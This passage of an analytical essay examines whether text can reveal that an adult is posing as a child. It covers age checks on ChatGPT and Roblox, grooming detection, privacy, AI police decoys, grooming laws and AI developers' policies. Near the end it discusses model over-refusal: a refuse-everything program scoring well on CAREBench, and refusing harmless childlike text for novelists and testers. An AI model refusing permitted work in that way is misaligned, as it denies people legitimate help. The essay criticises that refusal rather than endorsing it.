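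The fourth premise is therefore weak when text is the only evidence of whether a child is writing. Isis provides some evidence that adults who type by hand can be detected. There is no comparable evidence for adults who use language models, and there is good reason to expect worse results.

### Why doubtful users count as minors

Large services now estimate users' ages, though mostly to find children who claim to be adults. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) explains that ChatGPT's age estimate is based on how long an account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the age they gave. If the estimate is uncertain, the user gets the under-18 version, which restricts violent and sexual content. An adult can undo this by taking a selfie for Persona, an identity-checking company.

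It makes sense to treat doubtful users as minors when the danger is harmful content. Let p be the probability that a user is a minor, A the cost of wrongly restricting an adult, and M the cost of wrongly exposing a minor. Restricting the user is the better choice if

p > A / (A + M)

If exposing a minor is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, the service should restrict anyone with more than a 10% chance of being a minor.

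In a chat room for children, admitting an adult is the worse mistake. If it is nine times as bad as turning away a child, the service should admit only people with more than a 90% chance of being children. A user with a 50% chance of being a child should therefore see only the content allowed for minors and be kept out of the children's room. A service that labels such users "minor" and applies one set of rules would let them into the room.

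ChatGPT mostly avoids this problem because its under-18 version changes what the chatbot will write but does not put the user in contact with teenagers. An adult who ends up in that version is inconvenienced. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who objected to giving more personal details to prove their age.

The system also mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to an early 2026 Wall Street Journal report summarised by The Decoder. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so at that rate about 12 million minors would be without the protections. OpenAI may have improved the system since then.

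In more recent tests by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a child-safety group, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version of ChatGPT over many days, even after the testers told the chatbot they were 13 and it acknowledged this (*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated October 2026). Test accounts may lack the habits that reveal a real teenager, but the system still failed to act on a plain statement of age, which is a strong clue.

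### Services that group users by age

Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, has to keep both adults and harmful content away from them. Roblox (2025) announced that users would have to pass an age check before they could chat, and the rule took effect worldwide in January 2026. Users show their face to a camera and software estimates their age, or, if they are 13 or older, they can provide an identity document instead. Users of unknown age can't chat, so an adult can no longer get into a children's group because their age is uncertain.

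A wrong estimate still can. The table shows who can chat in games under the rules Roblox described to Ofcom in 2026. Every group has an exception for trusted friends.

| Estimated age | Can chat with |
|---|---|
| Under 9 | Nobody by default; under-13s if a parent agrees |
| 9 to 12 | Under-16s |
| 13 to 15 | Ages 9 to 17 |
| 16 to 17 | Ages 13 to 24 |
| 18 and over | Ages 16 and over, within the limits above |

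An adult whose age the software estimates as 15 can chat with nine-year-olds. Soon after the rule took effect, Engadget's *Roblox's age verification system is reportedly a trainwreck* cited reports that the system had placed an 18-year-old in the 13 to 15 group and a 23-year-old in the 16 to 17 group. The 23-year-old complained about not wanting to chat with children. Adults who want to chat with children would have no reason to complain, so public complaints are a poor guide to how often the system mistakes adults for minors.

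A small error rate can affect many people on a large service. Roblox's *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026) reports that 45% of its 144 million daily users had completed an age check after the first month, and that 27% of those, about 17.5 million, were 18 or older. If the system put one in a thousand of these adults in an under-16 group, 17,500 of them could chat with children. Most would be harmless, but Roblox would have told the children that these adults were about their own age.

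Age groups also protect children only where the service applies them. In tests in early 2026, the Australian regulator eSafety found that adults could send connection requests to young children on Roblox without a parent's consent, and that adults and children could reply to each other on forums outside the games. Roblox says it was meeting its legal obligations. In August it gave a court-enforceable promise to close these gaps within three months and to pay for an independent audit, which will also cover its age estimation. The audit should provide better evidence than the company's own figures.

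### Faces and documents

Roblox reports that age estimates from the faces of under-18s have a mean absolute error of 1.4 years, based on tests by a British certification body. If the same error applied to young adults and the errors followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would be about 1.75 years. The software would then place about 13% of people who had just turned 18 below 16, but only about 0.2% of those who had just turned 21 and practically nobody over 25.

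Real errors may well be larger for adults, and extreme ones more common than a bell curve predicts. But the calculation shows why a face check is a serious obstacle for a 40-year-old man and a weak one for an 18-year-old. A face check also has an advantage over any method that relies on messages, because a language model can write convincingly as a twelve-year-old but does not change the user's face on camera.

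A face check wrongly excludes children who look older than they are and adults who look young. Under the same assumptions, about 4% of children who had just turned 15 would appear to be 18 or older and lose contact with their friends. Roblox offers one chance to correct a mistake, partly because some parents had accidentally completed the check for their child.

An identity document gives an exact date of birth, so it suits people near an age boundary. But many children have no document of their own, and Roblox doesn't accept one from users under 13. A service that required documents from everyone would shut out many of the children it was trying to protect.

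A face or document check is good evidence about who is using an account at the time, but it is weaker evidence about later use and cannot establish who types the messages the next day. Roblox acknowledges that people share accounts and devices, for instance with a younger brother or sister.

Estimating age from voices has much the same limits as estimating it from faces. *Three Invisible Failure Modes* tested language models on judging children's age groups from six-second recordings, and the models misjudged between 12% and 38% of the children most of the time. The researchers also point out that a child who can repeat the check needs only one wrong answer to get past an age limit. The same would apply to an adult trying to enter a children's group.

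### Behaviour and contacts

To find accounts that no longer fit their checked age, Roblox also follows what users do. Roblox's *Beyond the Selfie* (2026) describes five kinds of signal:

- whom a user connects with, and how often
- which games they play, when and for how long
- the account's age and activity
- the language they use in chat
- broader patterns that Roblox's recommendation software has learned

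A separate model handles each kind of signal and produces a probability for each age band, and a final model combines these probabilities. If the face check placed a user among younger children but the user plays like a teenager or an adult, the user has to take another check. The system is unusual in looking for adults among children as well as children among adults.

The text model is a fine-tuned multilingual model, and Roblox trains the whole system on nearly 30 million accounts whose ages it considers reliable, but the company writes that no single signal is reliable enough. An adult who uses a language model to write like a child changes only one of the five signals. To pass as a child, he would still have to play, make friends and log in like one. However, an adult who uses the service only to contact children may leave few other signals.

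Roblox's accuracy figures are hard to interpret. Its model's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks users for each age band, exceeds 0.9, but we can't calculate from this how many children the model mistakes for adults. More than 99% of its high-confidence estimates stay in the same broad age band from one day to the next, but incorrect estimates can also stay the same.

When trained reviewers agreed that a user was an adult and the model was highly confident, the model agreed with them more than 80% of the time. In up to one in five of these cases, the model confidently put the user in another age band, though the reviewers may sometimes have been wrong. Roblox gives no comparable figure for children whom the model mistakes for adults.

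Users whose ages are reliably known also differ from other users, because some people are more willing than others to complete a strong age check. Roblox gives more weight to underrepresented kinds of user, which corrects for differences it can measure. But adults who pose as children are unlikely to appear in the data under their true age.

When the system estimates age from behaviour, it is likely to misjudge adults who enjoy children's games and children who share an account with a parent. The harm is modest if the only result is another face check, but it would be much greater if the service closed the account.

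### Detecting grooming across a conversation

A service can also look for what the offender is trying to do. A typical system labels each message by its apparent purpose, such as building trust or asking to meet, and tracks how these purposes change over a conversation. Many children ask where somebody lives, but the question is more suspicious when it comes from a new contact who has also asked for secrecy and a photograph.

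This kind of check doesn't depend on who wrote the words. It could catch groomers who give their real age, whom a search for adults posing as children would miss. A language model can change how an offender's requests sound, but to get an image, a meeting or money, the offender still has to ask for it or threaten the child.

Estimating a writer's age from text remains difficult. In *A corpus-assisted discourse analysis of children's and groomers' talk*, Evans and Lorenzo-Dus (2025) studied 75 conversations between adults and real children, supplied by British police. They found distinctive patterns in how each side wrote, but also strong similarities, perhaps because groomers copy children's writing to seem more like them. They warn that a list of tell-tale words is not enough to identify grooming.

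The researchers left out conversations with fewer than 200 words, and the rest averaged about 1,500, which is much more evidence than a single message provides. But financial sextortion may take only hours, so a system that waits for 1,500 words could flag it too late.

Cook, Zilka and colleagues (2022), in *Can We Automate the Analysis of Online Child Sexual Exploitation Discourse?*, sorted 6,772 chat messages into eleven kinds of predatory behaviour. The best models they tested labelled the messages consistently, but not as well as human experts. Since offenders had sent every message, the experiment couldn't measure how often the software would flag innocent conversations, which matters more to a service because nearly all of its conversations are innocent. Language models have improved greatly since 2022, so the comparison with experts may no longer hold.

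Another weakness is the training data, since most research uses the same collection of about 600 conversations with adult decoys. Evans and Lorenzo-Dus cite one comparison in which groomers used their main tactics about as often with decoys as with real children, so the collection is still useful. However, the offender Chiang and Grant studied blackmailed real children in ways that studies of decoys had not reported, and a system trained only on decoys might be worst at recognising such cases.

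Roblox has released a system called Sentinel, which looks for early signs that a child is in danger, according to Biometric Update's *Roblox to make age assurance for chat mandatory as of January 2026*. Meta told Ofcom, the British regulator, that it planned to use AI to find likely sexualised conversations between adults and teenagers in Instagram's private messages (Ofcom, 2026). If Meta relies on the ages in its own records to decide who is an adult, it could overlook an adult whose account gives his age as 15.

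Teenagers in relationships with each other are most at risk of being falsely flagged, because their messages may contain the same compliments, secrets and sexual talk. Relatives who ask a child to meet them could also be flagged by mistake. A person therefore has to read the conversation before the service acts, but people can read only a limited amount. In De Guzman (2026), *How Thorn is using AI to protect children*, Thorn's chief executive, Julie Cordua, says that distressing material causes burnout among the people who investigate cases and train the software. She considers AI essential for this work but insufficient without human experts and safer design. Thorn offers such software to platforms, so it has an interest in saying that AI is essential.

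### Limits on messages from strangers

A service can also stop strangers from contacting children. This does not show who the stranger is, but it does not require reading messages. In May 2026, Ofcom announced that Snap, whose app young Australian victims named most often, would by default block adult strangers from contacting children in the UK. Snap also agreed to stop encouraging children to add people they don't know, and to introduce age checks. Roblox agreed to let parents turn off direct chat for under-16s.

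There is no direct evidence yet that these limits help, though they probably will, since an offender who can't send a first message can't build trust. Ofcom stressed that its report did not assess the effect of the changes, because the companies had not made them.

Most of these limits apply only to adults, so the service has to know who is an adult. A 30-year-old whose account gives his age as 13 is treated as a child. A child who gave a false age of 18 or more in order to join would miss the protections for children. Ofcom found that 84% of children aged 8 to 12 used at least one of five large services with a minimum age of 13, though some of them may have used a supervised YouTube account, which is allowed.

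A limit on all strangers closes the first gap, because it also blocks adults who pass as children, but children lose more under it. A child who has no friends at school may have good ones in a game, and a child whose family is the problem may need to reach someone outside it. Roblox uses the strict rule for under-9s, who can't chat in games unless a parent agrees, and looser rules for teenagers. This division seems sensible because older children have more to lose from isolation and are better at judging strangers, even if the Isis pupils were poor at guessing ages.

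### The privacy objection

Several of these checks require a company to watch children closely to protect them. The strongest objection is that nearly all of these children have done nothing wrong and aren't talking to an offender. To find the few who are talking to one, the company reads every child's messages, including those about illness, sexuality or violence at home. A child who knows this may not ask a friend for help. If the company flags a child by mistake, a stranger can end up reading the messages, and perhaps so can the parent the child was afraid of.

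Children also can't easily refuse an age check. Roblox calls its check completely optional, but users who don't take it can't chat. Adults lose privacy too, because a service can't identify the children without checking everybody. Persona handles checks for both ChatGPT and Roblox, so one company processes faces or documents for two services with huge numbers of users. Companies can promise to delete this data, but users have no practical way to confirm the deletion.

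The objection is even stronger for encrypted messages. End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the sender's and the recipient's devices can read it. To scan such messages, a service must either give up the encryption or check each message on the device before the app scrambles it. Both expose private conversations to a third party. Once the scanning system exists, a government could demand that the service use it to search for other things, and a criminal who broke into it could reach the children it was meant to protect. Children need secure messages as much as adults do, and for some the threat is a person with access to the messaging company or the family phone.

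Supporters of scanning can reply that abuse is also a severe invasion of privacy. A child whose sexual images are held by a blackmailer has lost far more privacy than one whose messages a program scanned and ignored. Many victims also feel too guilty to tell anyone, so a service that waits for reports will miss them. Companies can also limit what they keep. Roblox deletes the images from face checks immediately after processing, and where it can, it stores summaries of users' behaviour instead of the full history. It doesn't encrypt chat and openly monitors all of it, so scanning there doesn't require weakening encryption.

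This reply is strong for grooming detection on a children's game service, where the system looks for serious harm and can catch offenders who use their real age. It is much weaker for reading children's private messages merely to estimate their ages. The loss of privacy is the same, but the benefit is doubtful because text is a poor guide to age and a language model can imitate the writing of a different age group.

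A company that runs an encrypted service can restrict messages from strangers, detect an account that contacts hundreds of children, and let a child forward a conversation when reporting it, all without scanning messages. Records of who contacts whom are also sensitive, but less so than the messages. These measures will miss a patient offender who writes to only one child, has become an accepted contact, and is never reported. Scanning might catch him, but it would also open every other child's messages to inspection.

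## When posing as a child is legitimate, and what the law forbids

The fifth premise is about weighing a check against the harm it does to real children, but a check may also hinder adults who have good reasons to write as children. How much it hinders them depends on where it applies. If language models refused to write in a child's voice, novelists, researchers and police officers could not use them for this purpose. A filter on a messaging service would affect only text that people send through it, so it would not affect most research and fiction.

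### Simulated children in research and training

Researchers can use simulated children to test how a chatbot responds to children without exposing real ones to its mistakes. *Evaluating LLM Safety Across Child Development Stages* (Murali, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) describes ChildSafe, a benchmark in which simulated children from four age groups between 6 and 17 each talk to a chatbot for five turns. Another model scores the chatbot's replies from 0 to 1 on nine aspects of safety. Four chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 0.797 with the simulated 9- to 11-year-olds but 0.715 with the 6- to 8-year-olds. All four did well on educational value and much worse on respecting boundaries, where they scored between 0.58 and 0.70.

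The way a simulated child writes affects how safe a chatbot appears in testing. *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* found that hinting that the user was a child raised models' safety scores by 8.6% to 46.8% compared with prompts that gave no sign of one, and that stating the age raised them by a further 9.9% to 30.4%. A tester who writes like an adult would therefore make chatbots look more dangerous to children than they are. One who exaggerates a child's style could make them look safer than they are, because a real ten-year-old who writes neatly gives the chatbot fewer clues.

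Murali and colleagues claim only that their simulated children are plausible. The youngest group's mean length of utterance was 4.2, compared with 4.1 in recordings of real children, and none of three language measures differed significantly. This is weak evidence of a match, because a test on a small sample can miss a real difference. More seriously, Shen and colleagues found that models mostly imitate the surface of childlike behaviour. ChildSafe can show how a chatbot answers simple, trusting messages, but it may miss problems that arise when a real six-year-old misunderstands the answer.

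Researchers differ on how much of this work to publish. Murali and colleagues released the instructions behind their simulated children so that others could repeat the tests, although they warn of misuse. Shen and colleagues restrict their platform to secure research settings, and DoppelBot's developers withheld the information behind its personas. Publication probably gives impostors little help with short chats, where untrained adults already pass as children. The case for secrecy is stronger if a simulation stays convincing for weeks.

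Avatars for training interviewers need realism for a different reason. *AI avatar tells you what happened* explains that in a suspected case of sexual abuse, the child's statement is often the only evidence, and leading questions can distort it. In one experiment it cites, a clown visited a daycare centre, and 20% of the children later wrongly agreed that he had told them to keep what they did together a secret. Interviewers who practise on an avatar can make mistakes without distorting a real child's statement.

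In *Using an AI-based avatar for interviewer training at Children's Advocacy Centers* (Baugerud, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), 68 professionals at a conference on child maltreatment questioned an avatar of a young girl, nearly all of them in virtual reality. A fine-tuned GPT-3 model produced her answers. The professionals rated her speech, appearance and expressions as somewhat realistic, though 17 wanted shorter delays before she answered and 12 thought she looked much older than seven.

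An avatar's mistakes can teach interviewers bad habits. Like a real child, this one said more in reply to open questions than to yes-or-no questions. But it also gave long answers to questions that begin "Do you remember", which young children often answer briefly, so someone who practises on it may conclude that such questions work. The avatar's face matters too, because, as *Multimodal Integration Challenges in Emotionally Expressive Child Avatars for Training Applications* (2025) points out, without emotional cues interviewers can't judge whether a question soothes or unsettles the child.

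A simple avatar with good feedback might train people better than one that uses realistic language but gives no feedback. The review *Extended reality (XR) in psychosocial and forensic interventions* describes a study adapted for Japan in which university students practised on avatars of 4- to 6-year-olds that chose their answers by preset probabilities. Among students who received feedback after each session, the share of recommended questions rose from 31.4% to 56.3%. *Controlled Yet Natural* (2025) describes a similar tool for counsellors on child helplines, who have to respond to whatever a child brings up.

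A novel in a child's voice has to convince readers who know that an adult wrote it. The narrator of Emma Donoghue's *Room* (2010) is a five-year-old who has spent his whole life in captivity and doesn't know it, so readers have to infer what has happened from what he describes. An exact transcript of a five-year-old's talk would have too many fragments to be readable at novel length, so novelists keep a few childlike features and drop the rest. A novel about abuse may also need a scene in which an adult manipulates a child. A filter for such scenes can't distinguish an imaginary child from a real one by the words alone.

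### Decoys

Unlike a novelist, a decoy must convince the reader that the child is real. The Dutch branch of Terre des Hommes, a children's charity, ran the best-known operation of this kind in 2013. It created Sweetie, a computer-generated ten-year-old Filipino girl, to find people who pay for the sexual abuse of children by webcam. Over ten weeks, more than 20,000 people approached her, and the charity gave police the details of 1,000 of them, from 71 countries. People typed Sweetie's messages, but the charity later developed a version that could chat by itself.

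Police can now buy similar software. 404 Media's *This ‘College Protester’ Isn’t Real. It’s an AI-Powered Undercover Bot for Cops* reported in 2025 that American police departments near the Mexican border were paying hundreds of thousands of dollars for Overwatch, made by the company Massive Blue. Its AI personas exchange messages with suspects by text and on social media. One persona is a shy, bilingual 14-year-old boy, according to Criminal Legal News. As of summer 2024, Overwatch had led to no known arrests.

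Other police forces have used AI to change or create a decoy's appearance. Connecticut police changed one in August 2026. In October, *Cops Used AI Generated Photos of a Child* (Cole, 2026) reported the arrest of a school maintenance worker who had tried to meet someone he thought was a 15-year-old boy. Neither case is evidence that a language model wrote the messages.

Undercover officers who pose as children already make arrests. A sting in Stamford, Connecticut, led to more than two dozen arrests in 2026, according to CBS News' *Stamford, Conn., police say undercover sting operation against internet predators* (2026). The case for letting a model write the messages therefore depends mainly on scale and on sparing officers months of sexual messages.

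Scale also strengthens the entrapment objection, that police may create crimes nobody would otherwise have committed. Under US federal law, if the government induced a crime, prosecutors must prove that the defendant was already disposed to commit it. In 1992 the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for ordering child pornography because government agents had sent him letters for more than two years before he ordered it. English courts can stop a prosecution if police went beyond offering an ordinary opportunity to break the law. Software could keep up friendly contact with thousands of people for months at little cost, which would resemble the agents' long correspondence in the American case.

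Police can answer much of this objection by limiting what the decoy does. It can wait for others to make contact, state its claimed age early and never be the first to mention sex. A program can follow those rules in every conversation, and defence lawyers can check the log to see whether it did.

Prosecutors also have to prove what the defendant believed. QBurgh's *Cop Used Fake Grindr Profile and This Torso Picture*, an article sympathetic to a man convicted in Michigan, describes an account with a photograph of a 27-year-old officer. Police say the account represented a 15-year-old, but QBurgh reports that the trial transcript shows no explicit acknowledgement of that age. The man plans to appeal. Stating the age early and unambiguously would prevent most disputes like this one.

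Using a language model also creates problems with evidence. If a simulated child's sentences grow too long and complex, a defendant could say they made him think he was talking to an adult or a program. Lawyers also can't cross-examine a model about why it wrote something, as they could an officer. If an officer approves each message before it is sent, she can answer for it in court, but police then lose much of the scale that made the software attractive.

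The hardest objection to answer is about oversight. The documents that 404 Media obtained through public records requests show that Overwatch's personas were also meant for gathering intelligence on "college protesters" and political activists. A police force could buy a tool to protect children and then use it against people who have committed no crime. Supporters can reply that a judge could approve each operation in advance and that police could publish the results, but secrecy about the product makes it hard to know whether anything like this happens.

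Civilian groups that run their own stings have even less supervision. The groups say they protect children, but some law enforcement officials warn that their tactics can jeopardise criminal investigations and public safety (Watford, 2026, *As ‘child predator hunters’ go viral, states grapple with the risks*). Language models would let these groups hold many more conversations.

If a messaging service checked for users posing as children, it would catch police decoys as well as impostors. The service could exempt police accounts only if it had a list of them, and offenders would have good reason to try to steal that list.

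### Offenders who said nobody seemed real

Decoys may also affect how offenders justify themselves. Wefers, Dieseth and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Deterring Online Child Grooming*, interviewed 14 men who had groomed children online. Five had convictions, one faced charges, and eight were under police investigation. Some said the people they chatted with hadn't seemed real. One "never thought people were real", so a stated age never made him stop. Another said he was only typing letters on a screen.

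Police had found most of the men through a decoy, and some of the men used this to justify what they had done. One man reasoned that he had been right that people online are never who they say they are, since the supposed child turned out to be an officer.

This evidence is limited. The remarks about unreality come mainly from two men, and all 14 men interviewed had reason to play down their behaviour. They had all sought help from the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, a charity that works to prevent child sexual abuse, and its staff conducted the interviews. However, the idea seems to be common. Wefers and colleagues cite an earlier study in which more than half of 38 people who had groomed online agreed that what happens online isn't real.

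More simulated children could strengthen this excuse by making it true more often. But a few decoys can deter offenders without doing so. Suppose that 5% of the apparent children in a chat room are decoys and that a man approaches 50 of them at random. His chance of meeting at least one decoy is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

On average, though, more than 47 of the 50 are real children. He runs a high risk of arrest, and his excuse is false almost every time he uses it. The excuse would become plausible only if simulated children made up a large share of the apparent children on a service. Companies or hobbyists could cause this by releasing unlabelled childlike characters, even if police used none.

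The interviews also suggest that signs that a chat partner is real can deter offenders. One man realised that a chat was not pure fantasy when the other person mentioned a location and recent world events, and he then blocked and reported them. Another said that at first he avoided anyone who told him they were 13. If offenders come to assume that every apparent child who says such things is a program, these signs will deter fewer of them.

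### What the law forbids

The same excuse could matter in court, because many grooming offences depend on what the accused believed. In England and Wales, an adult commits an offence by communicating sexually with a child under 16 for sexual gratification, unless he reasonably believes the child is 16 or over. If the "child" is an adult decoy, prosecutors charge an attempt, since a person can attempt a crime that the facts make impossible. Australia's federal grooming offences cover any recipient the sender believes to be under 16, including a fictitious person presented to the sender as real.

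In 2013 a Dutch court acquitted a man who had contacted a decoy, because the grooming offence required a real child. The Netherlands therefore changed its law, and since March 2019 the offence has also covered contact with someone who poses as a child, including by using a virtual child.

Laws like these allow a court to convict a man for what he wrote to an AI decoy, but prosecutors generally have to show that he thought it was a child. The claim that he thought it was a chatbot will sound more reasonable as chatbots become more common. His own messages may contradict that claim, for example if he told the decoy to hide the conversation from her parents.

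The best-known law about lying to children about age is Carly's Law, an Australian federal offence that took effect in June 2017 and carries up to ten years in prison. It is named after Carly Ryan, a 15-year-old from South Australia. A middle-aged man posed online as a young musician to befriend her, and murdered her in 2007. The law covers anything an adult does online to prepare or plan to harm, or engage in sexual activity with, a child under 16, and the statute lists misrepresenting one's age as one example.

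Carly's Law allows police to act before an offender has written anything sexual, but prosecutors have to prove that he was planning to harm a child. It doesn't matter whether he or a language model wrote the messages in which he poses as a child. A novelist or police decoy who writes as a child has no such plan and so commits no offence.

Connecticut has a charge called misrepresentation of age to entice a minor. Norwich police brought that charge and three others against a 31-year-old man accused of sexually explicit communication with a child, according to WTIC Radio's *Maryland man charged with enticing juvenile in Connecticut* (2026).

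Other laws require people to know when they are talking to a machine.

| Law | In force since | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Providers must make sure that people know they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious |
| California's bot law (SB 1001) | 1 July 2019 | Nobody may use a bot that hides what it is in order to deceive people into a purchase or influence their vote |
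| California's companion chatbot law (SB 243) | 1 January 2026 | Operators must say that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could take it for human |

None of these duties applies when a man asks a chatbot for a reply in a child's voice and copies it into a message. The chatbot's provider has to inform the person using it, who already knows it is an AI. The child who receives the message never interacts with the chatbot. Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, except for tools that only assist with standard editing. A copied message might still carry such a mark if it is long enough.

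Article 50's duty to inform mostly does not apply to police decoys, because it exempts AI systems authorised by law to detect or investigate crime. Even if a girl saw a label disclosing the AI, she might assume that her new friend was another twelve-year-old using a chatbot.

### What developers forbid

AI companies can act earlier, when someone asks for the text. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 bans content designed to impersonate a minor as part of its rule against grooming. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bans grooming and sexual or violent role-play involving minors, but has no separate rule on childlike personas. Google's policy of December 2024 bans impersonating someone in order to deceive, though the company may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. All three policies ban sexual content about children, but none bans writing in a child's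 voice as such.

*CAREBench* (Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 500 prompts that a responsible model should decline or redirect. Some sought help with exploiting children, including by impersonation, and others read like messages from children at risk. Claude Fable 5 responded unacceptably to 2.3% of the prompts and GPT-5.4 to 58.0%. GPT-5.5 did clearly better than GPT-5.4 but still failed on 47% of the prompts about online grooming and child exploitation.

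Three language models graded the responses, with instructions to give no credit for a fictional, research or professional purpose if the answer would still help someone harm a child. This is sensible for a grooming script, because anyone could copy and use it. But the benchmark doesn't measure how often models refuse legitimate requests. When Krishna-Kumar and colleagues tested a program that refused everything, the graders rated 99.9% of its responses acceptable. A developer who relied on this score alone would therefore have no reason to make a model help with legitimate requests, such as a novelist's.

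### One text and three people who want it

Suppose a novelist, a safety tester and a stranger each ask a language model for the same few lines, in which a twelve-year-old complains about a maths test and mentions a favourite game. The novelist wants them for a chapter, the tester wants to see how a chatbot replies to them, and the stranger wants to send them to a child.

The stranger's request is wrong because of his intent, which a court would examine using his devices and other messages as evidence. A model has only the request, and the stranger can say he is writing a novel. Judging the output is also difficult. In the *CAREBench* study, pairs of parents who assessed the same responses agreed 78% of the time.

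Disclosure works for novelists, whose readers know that the child is invented, but it is a poor general rule. Police decoys can't disclose what they are. Researchers testing whether readers recognise an impostor can't disclose it beforehand either, though they can explain afterwards, as they did in Isis. Disclosure also doesn't make contact safe, since many groomers give their real age.

The audience is a better guide, because it is sometimes clear from the request. A reply to something a child has just written has a particular recipient, unlike a chapter of a story. Users can conceal where the text is going, but this clue still lets a model treat a live conversation with a child more cautiously than a story.

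Refusing to write such harmless lines for any of the three people would achieve little, because the stranger could easily write them himself, and the novelist and the tester would lose a useful tool. Refusal makes more sense when someone wants sexual content about a child, ways to secretly win a child's trust, or an imitation of a particular child. Few legitimate users need these, and developers could give vetted researchers and training organisations separate access where their work requires it.

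Once the stranger has his text, the messaging service is better placed to act than the model, because it can see which account receives the message and how many other children he has contacted. A check there would hardly affect the novelist or the tester, since neither sends the text to a child. The people wrongly flagged would mostly be police decoys and real children.
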